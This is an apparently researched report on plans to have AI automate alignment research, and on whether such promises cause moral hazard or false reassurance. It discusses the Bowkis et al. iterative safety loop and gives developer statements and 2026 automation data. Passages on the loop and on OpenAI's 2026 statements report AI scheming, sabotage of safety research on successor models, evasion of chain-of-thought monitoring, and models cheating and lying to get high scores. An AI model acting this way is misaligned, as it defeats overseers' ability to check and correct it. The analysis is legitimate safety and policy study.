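# Moral hazard and false reassurance from promises that AI will solve alignment

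## What it means to have AI solve alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Automated alignment means having AI systems do a large and growing share of the research on that problem. Several frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, plan to rely on it for the more powerful systems they expect to build. This plan may lead people to take fewer precautions long before anyone carries it out, because they expect a solution later.

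Alignment concerns a system's aims, which are separate from its competence and from morality. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that an aligned system could try to follow its instructions but be too limited to succeed, or could faithfully run a huge phishing attack for a scammer. The field is small. By estimates in the same article, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did in 2025. Most AI research goes into making systems faster, cheaper and more capable.

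The long-term concern is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists, and researchers disagree about how to define it and how dangerous a misaligned one would be.

### Why human supervision may fail

Developers train current models partly by having people rate or correct the models' answers, then making the highly rated behaviour more likely. This method depends on the raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and concluded that the techniques of the time would not carry over to superintelligence.

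People can often check work they could not have done themselves, so a gap in ability does not by itself rule out supervision. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, traces the difficulty to a particular kind of task. It calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, like proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and fuzzy if it has none and experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, people make systematic errors. A model that learns from human approval on those tasks learns these errors too, and a reviewer with the same blind spots will probably miss them.

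Many tasks in alignment research are hard to check directly. Researchers can make a model more capable by scoring it on a benchmark, changing the training and scoring it again. But they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would turn against its developers. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal workings or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real case.

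Other sciences also depend on fallible judgement, but repeated testing usually corrects their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium, the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to drop the idea. But releasing a sufficiently powerful AI might be the test that exposes a mistake about it, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the correction could then come too late.

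All of this is a forecast about systems nobody has built. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks models have become better aligned with each generation. But Transformer quotes him as conceding that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman.

### The plan in steps

If AI systems come to do much of the work that makes AI more capable, progress in capabilities could outpace a safety effort that still depends on several hundred people. Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, makes this argument for automating alignment research in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He recommends that before anyone tries to align a superintelligence, people build an AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Leike proposed much the same goal in 2022 and called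 it a minimum viable product for alignment, or "alignment MVP".

In outline, the plan runs as follows:

1. Build an AI about as good at alignment research as the best human researchers.
2. Check that it is trustworthy, and in particular that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
3. Run many copies of it alongside the human researchers.
4. Use their work to align the next, more capable model, and gather the evidence on whether that model is safe enough to use.
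5. Add the new model to the research workforce and repeat, with humans doing a smaller share each time.

Carlsmith argues that, as a matter of logic, an AI researcher of top human quality should be no harder to build safely than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build the superintelligence directly could also build the researcher, and would then have its help with the rest. People might also be able to build the researcher but not the superintelligence. Carlsmith also thinks the researcher is much easier to build safely, a stronger claim that he allows others may dispute. Even if both claims are true, people might fail to build a trustworthy AI researcher, or might build one and find that no amount of research at that level is enough to align a superintelligence.

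Bowkis and colleagues set out the loop more exactly. They number the successive models Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on. In each round, copies of Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1, and produce an "overall safety assessment". This is an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

the probability, given everything the research has turned up, that the next model has no hidden objective of this kind. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2. For that reason the assessment must also cover a second point: whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research well enough to rely on it in the following round. The hope is that each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so that aligning it stays within its predecessor's reach.

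The loop works only if Agent 0 is sound and each later assessment is correct. Humans have to assess Agent 0 without help from a trusted AI researcher. As an illustration, if each later assessment independently had a 2 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model, the chance of at least one wrong clearance over ten rounds would be about 18 percent. Real errors would not be independent. Successive agents may share training data and flaws, and a scheming agent early in the chain could sabotage the research on later ones, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

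The plan could also fail if a developer has a capable and trustworthy AI researcher but gives it too little computing power, staff or time to finish the job. Carlsmith regards this as an extremely serious way to fail and offers no clever remedy. He considers restraint in building more capable systems extremely important even if automated alignment research works.

### Assistant, researcher, successor

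Talk of AI "solving alignment" covers arrangements that leave very different amounts of work to people.

In the most modest version, people choose the question and design the study, and an AI assistant writes code, runs the experiment and plots the results. Developers already work this way. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their written reasoning and spot attempted misuse even before AI coding agents became popular in late 2025.

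AI can also act as a researcher under human direction, taking an open-ended problem, choosing its own methods and returning a finding. Bowkis and colleagues describe how the human role might shrink. Early on, agents try to improve a model's score on some measure of alignment or build environments for testing it, while humans set the targets and decide what the results mean overall. Later, agents invent the measures and research approaches themselves and increasingly write the safety assessments. Humans then resemble a funding body reviewing the output of a grant. They still have authority over the work, but the agents make most of the difficult judgements.

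At full handover, which Carlsmith calls "hand-off", humans no longer play any meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. An alignment MVP does not require full handover. People could let an automated research process run, evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they see a problem. The protection this gives depends on how well they can recognize problems, and supervision has the same limitation.

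A developer's statement that "AI will help us with alignment" is already true if it means that AI will assist human researchers. If it means that people will hand the research over to AI, it is a prediction about systems whose work people may be unable to check, and the success of coding assistants is weak evidence for it.

### How far automation has come in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from developers, who choose what to measure and how. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also work as a safety or alignment researcher.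 Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, and OpenAI admits in the same post that it has not yet found a safe route to full RSI with aligned systems.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but the amount of work agents do is a poor measure of how independently they do it. Over the preceding six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

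A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the gain could be because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

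One finding in the update bears directly on alignment. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For the newer model, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited every idea they named to people.

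Anthropic published a broader index on 17 September. It grades the company's research and development work on a six-level scale, adapted from the research organisation Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of the work while a human researcher supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above the level at which AI "collaborates", and none was fully autonomous.

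Claude also did the grading. According to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (2026), one Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 activities, another investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's contribution. Anthropic warns that a model may share the errors of the models it grades.

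METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a partial outside check on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff. METR's central estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, with significant uncertainty. But according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

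Outsiders cannot fully verify even this assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Company figures are not always inflated, however. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

On these measures, AI in late 2026 is a heavily used assistant and, for a growing share of tasks, a supervised researcher. The headline figures cover AI research in general, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. They do not establish that alignment research, which involves many fuzzy judgements, is speeding up as much. If alignment research is speeding up less, automation could at first widen the gap between capabilities and alignment research, which it is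 supposed to close.

The full plan therefore has not been carried out, and whether it will work is an open technical question. Developers have nonetheless told the public about it. This report uses "the promise" to mean a public statement that AI will solve alignment for later, more powerful AI, or that developers plan for it to do so. Companies are setting research budgets and release dates, and legislators are deciding which rules to write, before anyone knows whether the promise will come true. How does expecting AI to solve alignment affect these decisions?

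## Moral hazard and the effects confused with it

People who fear that a promised solution will weaken present effort often call this moral hazard, a term from insurance for taking less precaution because someone else will bear part of the loss. But a company or regulator might do less for other reasons, including a sound judgement that less is needed. These reasons can look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies.

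### Moral hazard in insurance

Nineteenth-century insurers used "moral hazard" loosely, some to mean arson by policyholders and others to mean carelessness or bad character in general. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes an 1885 commentator who complained that the term involved "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception".

The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed moral hazard in a 1963 paper on medical care, as one of the practical limits on insurance. Ideally, he wrote, insured people would have no control over the insured event, but in practice they always have some. Owners cannot prevent every fire, but their carelessness makes one more likely. Arrow also noted that people with medical insurance tend to use more medical care.

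Five years later another economist, Mark Pauly, argued that this behaviour was "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", as quoted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from a health economics institute. The patient gets the extra treatment, while everyone who buys the insurance shares the cost. Pauly concluded that full insurance is not always best, and Arrow agreed in a published reply.

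*The morals of moral hazard* explains that economists now separate ex ante moral hazard, which affects how likely a loss is, from ex post moral hazard, which concerns what people do after the loss. Fire insurance is the standard ex ante example, and it is the closer model for AI because the worry is what developers do before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a house worth 200,000 dollars has a 2 percent chance of burning down in a given year, and a 1,000-dollar precaution would reduce the chance to 1 percent. The precaution lowers the expected loss by 1 percent of 200,000 dollars, or 2,000 dollars. An uninsured owner who wants to keep expected costs down therefore buys it, but a fully insured owner doesn't, because the insurer would cover the loss either way.

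Partial insurance can go either way. An owner who bears 40 percent of the loss saves 800 dollars and does not buy the precaution, while one who bears 60 percent saves 1,200 and does. In general, the owner buys it when

share of the loss borne × reduction in risk × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

In this example the owner has to bear more than half the loss.

The fully insured owner loses 1,000 dollars a year because the insurer cannot observe or trust the owner's behaviour. The insurer has to assume that owners don't take the precaution, and must charge 4,000 dollars for full cover to break even. If it could see the precaution, it could charge 2,000, and the owner would pay 3,000 in all, including the precaution. Insurers deal with this problem partly through inspections and partly through coinsurance, which leaves the customer with some of any insured loss.

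### Risk compensation and morale hazard

Protection that doesn't shift the loss to anyone else can also lead people to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. A driver wearing a seat belt, for example, may drive faster because a crash is less likely to be fatal. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by taking more risks. Researchers still dispute how large the effect is.

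In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) prefer the term "risk compensation" when the same person chooses both the protection and the risky behaviour. They treat a seat-belt law as closer to moral hazard because a government supplies the protection. But the driver still bears the injury, so under the insurance definition the seat-belt case is also risk compensation.

Risk compensation need not cancel the benefit of a safety measure. Suppose a seat belt halves the chance that a crash kills the driver, who then drives faster and has 20 percent more crashes. The driver's risk of death is still 40 percent lower than before, and journeys are quicker. Wagner points out in *Geoengineering* that such a response can be rational. But pedestrians get no protection from the belt and face the full increase in crashes, which the driver has little reason to take into account.

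The owner in the house example compares costs, but some people stop thinking about a danger once they have insurance, and leave a candle burning. Insurers call this morale hazard. In an online discussion in 2021, Andrew Lockley summarised the distinction as malfeasance (moral hazard) against recklessness (morale hazard). His version of moral hazard is narrower than that of economists, who include an owner who honestly decides that a sprinkler system isn't worth the money. The remedies also differ. Raising the owner's share of the loss from 40 to 60 percent changes the decision of someone who is comparing costs, but it may do nothing for someone who has forgotten about fire and might only need a reminder.

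### Mitigation deterrence

Researchers worked out many of these distinctions in the debate over geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many environmentalists feared that the prospect of such technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and they called this moral hazard. *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering* (Lockley and Coffman, 2016) concludes that these environmentalists were generally misapplying the term. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* (Wagner and Merk, 2019) describes the effect as a version of crowding out, in which one action displaces another.

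A more specific term is mitigation deterrence. In *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by Negative Emissions Technologies*, Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield define it as the prospect of reduced or delayed mitigation from introducing or considering another intervention. The definition doesn't require an insurer or a transfer of losses, and it covers unintended effects. The same idea applies to AI if the prospect of automated alignment delays safety research, testing or regulation.

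Markusson and colleagues do not treat mitigation deterrence as harmful in itself. If the new technology really can replace the old measure, doing less of the old measure may be sensible. The danger grows the more people overestimate the new technology as a substitute, and when the old measure served several purposes. Cutting emissions, for example, also reduces deaths from air pollution, which removing carbon dioxide later would not. Similarly, research that aligns a future AI would not undo the harm done by criminals who misused an earlier one.

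*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) describes three ways in which counting on carbon removal could leave more carbon in the air. In "substitution and failure", planners replace emissions cuts with future removal, some of which never happens, though the swap may have looked economically rational at the time. "Rebounds" are extra emissions caused by the removal effort, such as when captured carbon dioxide is used to pump more oil. In "mitigation foregone", people cut emissions less without any formal plan to make up the difference.

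McLaren illustrates mitigation foregone with volunteers who plant trees expected to absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. Each party's expectation may be reasonable on its own, but the trees can offset at most one party's emissions. Several AI companies, a regulator and a charity that funds safety research could make the same mistake, each doing less because it expects the same future breakthrough. Rebounds have a parallel too, since AI that can do alignment research may also speed up work that makes AI more capable.

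McLaren estimated that the three effects together could add up to 1.4°C of warming. He deliberately calculated a worst case, using rough estimates of how much each effect might contribute and leaving out ways carbon removal might encourage emissions cuts.

None of this settles whether a society should develop the technology. Reynolds (2014) argues in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation* that the concern is not a reason to restrict research if the aim is to minimise climate risk. Jebari and colleagues object that talk of moral hazard presents the technology and emissions cuts as alternatives, when policymakers can pursue both and adopt further policies to limit any weakening of efforts to cut emissions. They suggest that this framing could itself weaken those efforts by making people think the technology can replace emissions cuts. A government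 could likewise fund research on automated alignment while requiring companies to test their current models.

In *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering* (2010), the philosopher Benjamin Hale goes through fifteen versions of the moral hazard argument and finds that each needs a separate account of what is wrong with the behaviour it predicts. One version is that geoengineering would let people avoid responsibility for their emissions. Someone who thinks emissions are wrong only because they do harm could reply that if the technology removes the harm, it removes the wrong. Similarly, a critic who showed that AI developers take less precaution would still have to show why this was bad.

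### Rational reliance and false reassurance

Rational reliance means reducing precautions now only as far as a well-founded expectation of a later solution justifies. The house in the earlier example might have an uninsured owner, with the town about to open a fire station next door that would limit the damage from a fire to 80,000 dollars. The 1,000-dollar precaution would then save only 800 dollars, so the owner could reasonably skip it. The insured owner, who bore 40 percent of the loss, would also have saved only 800 dollars and also skipped the precaution. The two owners would look equally careless to a neighbour, but only the insured one leaves a loss for other people to pay.

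If the station might never open, the decision depends on how likely it is to open in time. At a 50 percent chance the expected damage from a fire is 140,000 dollars, the precaution saves 1,400, and the owner should buy it. At 95 percent it saves 860, and the owner should not. (The same reasoning about future tools in general needs a fuller model, because delay and irreversible mistakes matter too.)

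Now suppose that the evidence supports 50 percent but the owner believes 95, perhaps because the mayor keeps promising that the station is nearly ready. This is false reassurance, a belief that risk is lower than the evidence supports. The owner is falsely reassured even if they buy the precaution anyway, for example because a law requires it. Moral hazard involves no such mistake, since a fully insured owner can know the exact chance of a fire and still have no financial reason to reduce it.

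Accurate information about the fire station would therefore help the owner who trusted the mayor, but it would not change the fully insured owner's incentives. Markusson and colleagues similarly argue that, in climate policy, better informing decision-makers would not end mitigation deterrence, because political and economic interests also sustain it.

### Who would be the insurer?

When a developer expects AI to solve alignment, it is not obvious who insures whom. In the geoengineering debate, Lin (2013) compared research on the technology to an insurance policy, with the government as the insurer and the public as the insured. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes this account, then tests it in an experiment that found no detectable effect.

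If Lin's comparison were applied to AI, the developer would be the insurer, because it promises the remedy, and the public would be the insured. But an insurer pays when the loss occurs, whereas a developer that failed to align a superintelligence would not compensate everyone harmed, and probably could not. People who demanded fewer precautions because they believed the promise would bear the loss themselves. If they were mistaken to demand fewer, the mistake would be a case of false reassurance rather than moral hazard.

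The analogy works better with the developer as the insured and the public as the insurer. The developer chooses how much precaution to take, and outsiders bear most of the loss if it chooses badly. For example, an accident might cost the world $1 trillion, of which the developer would lose at most its entire value of $100 billion. Spending $2 billion to reduce the chance of that accident by one percentage point would save the world $10 billion in expectation but the developer only $1 billion, so a developer that counted only its own losses would not spend the money.

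Unlike an ordinary insurer, however, the public never agreed to cover the risk, charges no premium, and has no contract it could decline to renew. Its closest equivalents to an insurer's tools are liability law, which makes the company bear more of the loss, and regulation, which can require inspections. The developer also differs from an insured homeowner in that, in the worst cases, its own staff and their families could die along with everyone else. This gives the staff a personal reason for caution that no insurance policy removes.

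Outsiders would bear most of the loss whether or not anyone expected AI to solve alignment, so the promise does not create this moral hazard but could worsen it. A developer that believes the promise will think that precautions taken now achieve less, and a regulator that believes it may see less need for inspections or strict liability, which would otherwise push the developer to be careful.

### What a claim of harm has to show

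To show that the promise does harm, a critic must establish four links:

1. A developer makes the promise.
2. Someone whose decisions affect the risk believes it.
3. That person or organisation takes less precaution because of it.
4. Risk rises as a result.

The first is mostly a matter of reading what developers have said, and checking whether they promised assistance or full handover.

Even if a company doesn't believe its own promise and makes it to persuade a regulator to wait, the argument still holds if the regulator believes it. Hale's list includes a version of this for geoengineering, in which the technology gives an excuse to people who already wanted to avoid other measures. If nobody believes the excuse and the company would have acted the same way without it, the promise has no effect.

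The causal claim in the third link is the hardest to justify, because a critic has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the promise, which nobody can observe directly. A company might cut safety spending because it is short of money, then cite automated alignment when journalists ask about the cut. An earlier paper by McLaren, *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management* (2016), notes that deterrence remains difficult to detect in practice. A promise can also have the opposite effect, and the same paper considers whether the prospect of a drastic technology might galvanise people into cutting emissions.

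Even a real drop in precaution may not raise risk overall, as the driver with the seat belt shows. The critic has to subtract the protection the new technology provides from the protection people gave up. This judgement should rest on what people could have known at the time. If a well-founded plan fails through bad luck, people will have taken too little precaution, but relying on the plan may still have been reasonable.

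### Three test cases

A laboratory might cut its safety team from 100 people to 50 and say that AI systems will take over the work. Precaution may not fall if the AI systems already do that work reliably, or if the laboratory spends the savings on computing power for automated alignment research that is at least as useful. If the laboratory overestimates what the systems can do, its managers are falsely reassured, and the cut is an example of mitigation deterrence. If the managers understand the risk but know that others would bear most of the damage, the cut is an example of moral hazard. Moral hazard is the more likely explanation if the laboratory would have kept the team had it been liable for the full loss. Better evidence about the AI systems might change the minds of managers who were falsely reassured, but it would not change the minds of managers who already knew the risk.

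When a regulator postpones safety rules because developers promise that AI will solve alignment, the delay is mitigation deterrence. The regulator is not insured in any ordinary sense, although officials may personally lose much less than the public. Waiting could still be rational reliance if the regulator can act quickly when the evidence changes and a later rule would be better informed. It is much harder to defend if the rules take three years to write and dangerous systems might arrive in two. The delay can also increase moral hazard among developers, who face no inspection in the meantime.

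The third case is an alignment researcher who moves to biosecurity because she expects AI to do her old job better within a few years. She isn't leaving anyone else to bear the consequences of a risk she has taken, so this isn't moral hazard. Her reliance on AI is reasonable if her forecast is well founded and her skills are more useful in the new field, but she is falsely reassured if she has believed an exaggerated forecast. But alignment has only several hundred researchers. If a hundred of them left because of the same forecast, each assuming that enough others would stay to check the AI's work, too few might remain to do the checking that the plan depends on, even though each decision had seemed reasonable on its own.

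## How developers have presented AI-assisted alignment to the public

A critic who blames the promise for harm must first show that a developer made it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written at length about using AI for alignment, but their statements commit them to very different things. They fall into four kinds, from strongest to weakest:

- **Forecast:** the developer states what will happen, for example that AI will align superintelligence by a given year. If it doesn't happen, the developer was wrong.
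- **Goal:** the developer states what it is trying to do. It can miss a goal without having said anything false.
- **Research hypothesis:** the developer makes a claim that would put the goal within reach if true, such as that checking alignment research is easier than doing it. Experiments can count for or against it.
- **Fallback:** the developer offers AI's help in case people cannot solve the problem themselves.

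One document can contain several of these, and a hurried reader can easily take a goal for a forecast.

### OpenAI's plan in 2022 and 2023

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu said their goal was to build an AI system aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems". They planned to train AI with human feedback, then train it to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train it to do alignment research itself. As models improved, people would spend less time producing research and more time reviewing it. They hoped to eventually "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor" to the models. This would give AI a much larger role than that of a coding assistant, but not full control of the research, because people would still review the results.

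The plan depended on two hypotheses. The first was that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance. As evidence that such assistance works, the authors reported that people found 50 percent more flaws in a model's summaries, on average, when the model also wrote critical comments on them. But reviewers of alignment research often have nothing as definite to check it against as the source text of a summary. The second hypothesis was that an AI researcher would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and would therefore be easier to align than a general or superhuman system.

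The closest thing to a forecast was OpenAI's claim that it could "likely" build systems aligned enough to substantially advance alignment research, even without fundamentally new ideas. Advancing the research is much less than solving the problem. OpenAI also wrote that nobody knew of a solution that would keep working indefinitely as AI improved. It warned that an AI assistant could amplify its own subtle biases in the research, and that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if misaligned, in which case "we won't get much help from our own systems".

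In his argument for an "alignment MVP", also from 2022, Leike reasoned that people might find a complete solution to alignment themselves, but that if they couldn't, an AI that does alignment research could take them further. He acknowledged that such a system might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. By the time it was useful, AI might already be automating machine-learning research in general.

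The boldest statement came a year later, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, announced a new team that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then (a later section covers what became of the pledge). The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to "iteratively align superintelligence".

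Leike and Sutskever described three jobs that had to come before anyone could rely on the first AI researcher:

1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge, partly by using AI to help evaluate AI.
2. Check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

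Leike and Sutskever presented all of this as a goal, writing that "we don't have a solution" for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. They were optimistic but said they were "not guaranteed to succeed". In a footnote, they set a demanding standard for success, which required both a method that worked and evidence and arguments that would convince the machine-learning and safety community.

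OpenAI wrote that the team's work would add to the company's existing efforts to make current models safer, not replace them, and that managing superintelligence would also require new institutions for governance.

### Anthropic's early caution

Anthropic had published its own strategy four months before the Superalignment announcement. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It described a range of possibilities, from existing techniques already being largely sufficient to the problem being essentially unsolvable. In between, AI might cause a catastrophe unless people did a great deal of scientific and engineering work. Anthropic did not claim to know which was true, and noted that the worst case might look like the best until very powerful systems existed.

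Its main claim about AI assistance was that "the only way" to supply enough supervision would be for AI systems to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. A company could accept this strong research hypothesis and still leave alignment research to people. It mentioned AI assistance with alignment research only in passing, as something more honest models would make possible. Anthropic was also pursuing several other lines of work, including mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model.

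Google DeepMind's April 2025 technical safety approach was similarly broad. It included AI-assisted oversight as one defence against misalignment, alongside monitoring and access controls that could limit the damage if a model were misaligned anyway. In 2024, Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced the goal of advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The company didn't say in the announcement that AI would do the safety research.

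### Anthropic's statements in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was describing AI systems that do research as something it already had in early form. In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published that June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark forecast that if the current trend held, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. This forecast was about capabilities, and they also reported that Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing goals for research and engineering.

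Their best example of automated alignment was an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

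Favaro and Clark did not conclude that alignment was under control. Scientific American quotes a passage in which Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research, among other things, could "keep up".

In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that automating alignment research was becoming more important "to let safety research keep pace". That explains why Anthropic wants automation to work, but it is not evidence that it will. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more careful in the technical account, starting with its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They conclude that automation "may be practical in the near term" for failures that researchers already know how to measure, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to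 tell users what they want to hear. They contrast these failures with fuzzier tasks that people struggle to supervise.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work: running alignment experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and directly making particular models more aligned. He counts designing a benchmark as part of the second. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied ran experiments and improved models, using existing benchmarks. OpenAI's goals in 2022 and 2023 would have required AI to do all three kinds of work well.

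In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, adapted a document written for colleagues into a public post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones, which are the systems that the promise of AI-assisted alignment concerns.

### OpenAI's statements in 2026

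OpenAI wrote more tentatively about alignment in September 2026 than in 2023. It said it was pursuing automated research partly because such research "could help us solve alignment". It added that it could not assume safety progress would keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems could be harder to monitor.

On the same day, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a personal essay with a sharper warning, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This leaves open that developers could responsibly continue at a slower pace, but it rules out treating a future solution as a reason to carry on at full speed. Pachocki expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards.

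He still wanted AI's help. The first of OpenAI's three priorities, as he described them, includes building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem", while finding ways to keep people involved. He also wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how a model's training carries over to new situations. He thought researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI, which makes AI's help close to a fallback.

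Without such a theory, OpenAI relies heavily on tests and monitoring. Its main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI expects to need more powerful AI to make progress on alignment, but one of its main ways of checking such AI is becoming less reliable. Pachocki was hopeful that researchers could improve the monitoring, but didn't claim that they had.

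The most prominent warning since then came from Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee. In three public lectures that autumn, speaking only for himself, he argued that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. According to Christiano and Wiblin's (2026) summary, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, "none of the fixes on offer can yet be counted on to work". Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now.

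Anthropic has warned investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI #193*, by thezvi, quotes the warning from Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The warning makes the forecast about capabilities more urgent but does not add any forecast that alignment will keep up.

### Deadlines and plans for failure

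The Superalignment deadline for solving the core technical problem falls in July 2027. OpenAI's March 2028 target is only for an automated AI researcher. If OpenAI meets this target exactly, the kind of tool that the 2023 plan depended on will arrive about eight months after the team was supposed to have finished using it. OpenAI's September 2026 post sets no new date for solving alignment.

Even the 2028 date has been described in different ways. In 2025, The Information reported it as a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki about what OpenAI expected to have. OpenAI now describes its companion target, a research intern planned for September 2026, as a goal.

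The table compares the main statements. When a document contains several kinds of claims, the table lists those most directly relevant to AI doing alignment work.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Date | If the plan falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2022 | Goal, supported by research hypotheses | None | No specific response |
| Leike's "alignment MVP", 2022 | Research hypothesis, partly a fallback | None | No specific response |
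| Anthropic, March 2023 | Research hypothesis about supervision | None | Warn the world; possibly halt AI progress |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Goal | July 2027, for the core technical problem | Use the findings to "plan appropriately" |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Research hypothesis, with early results | 2027, for AI that can do weeks-long tasks | Have the option to slow or pause |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Goal for the AI researcher; hypothesis that it could help solve alignment | March 2028, for the AI researcher | Slow or stop unsafe development |
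| Pachocki, September 2026 | Goal, partly a fallback | None for alignment | Slow down and adopt mandatory safety standards |

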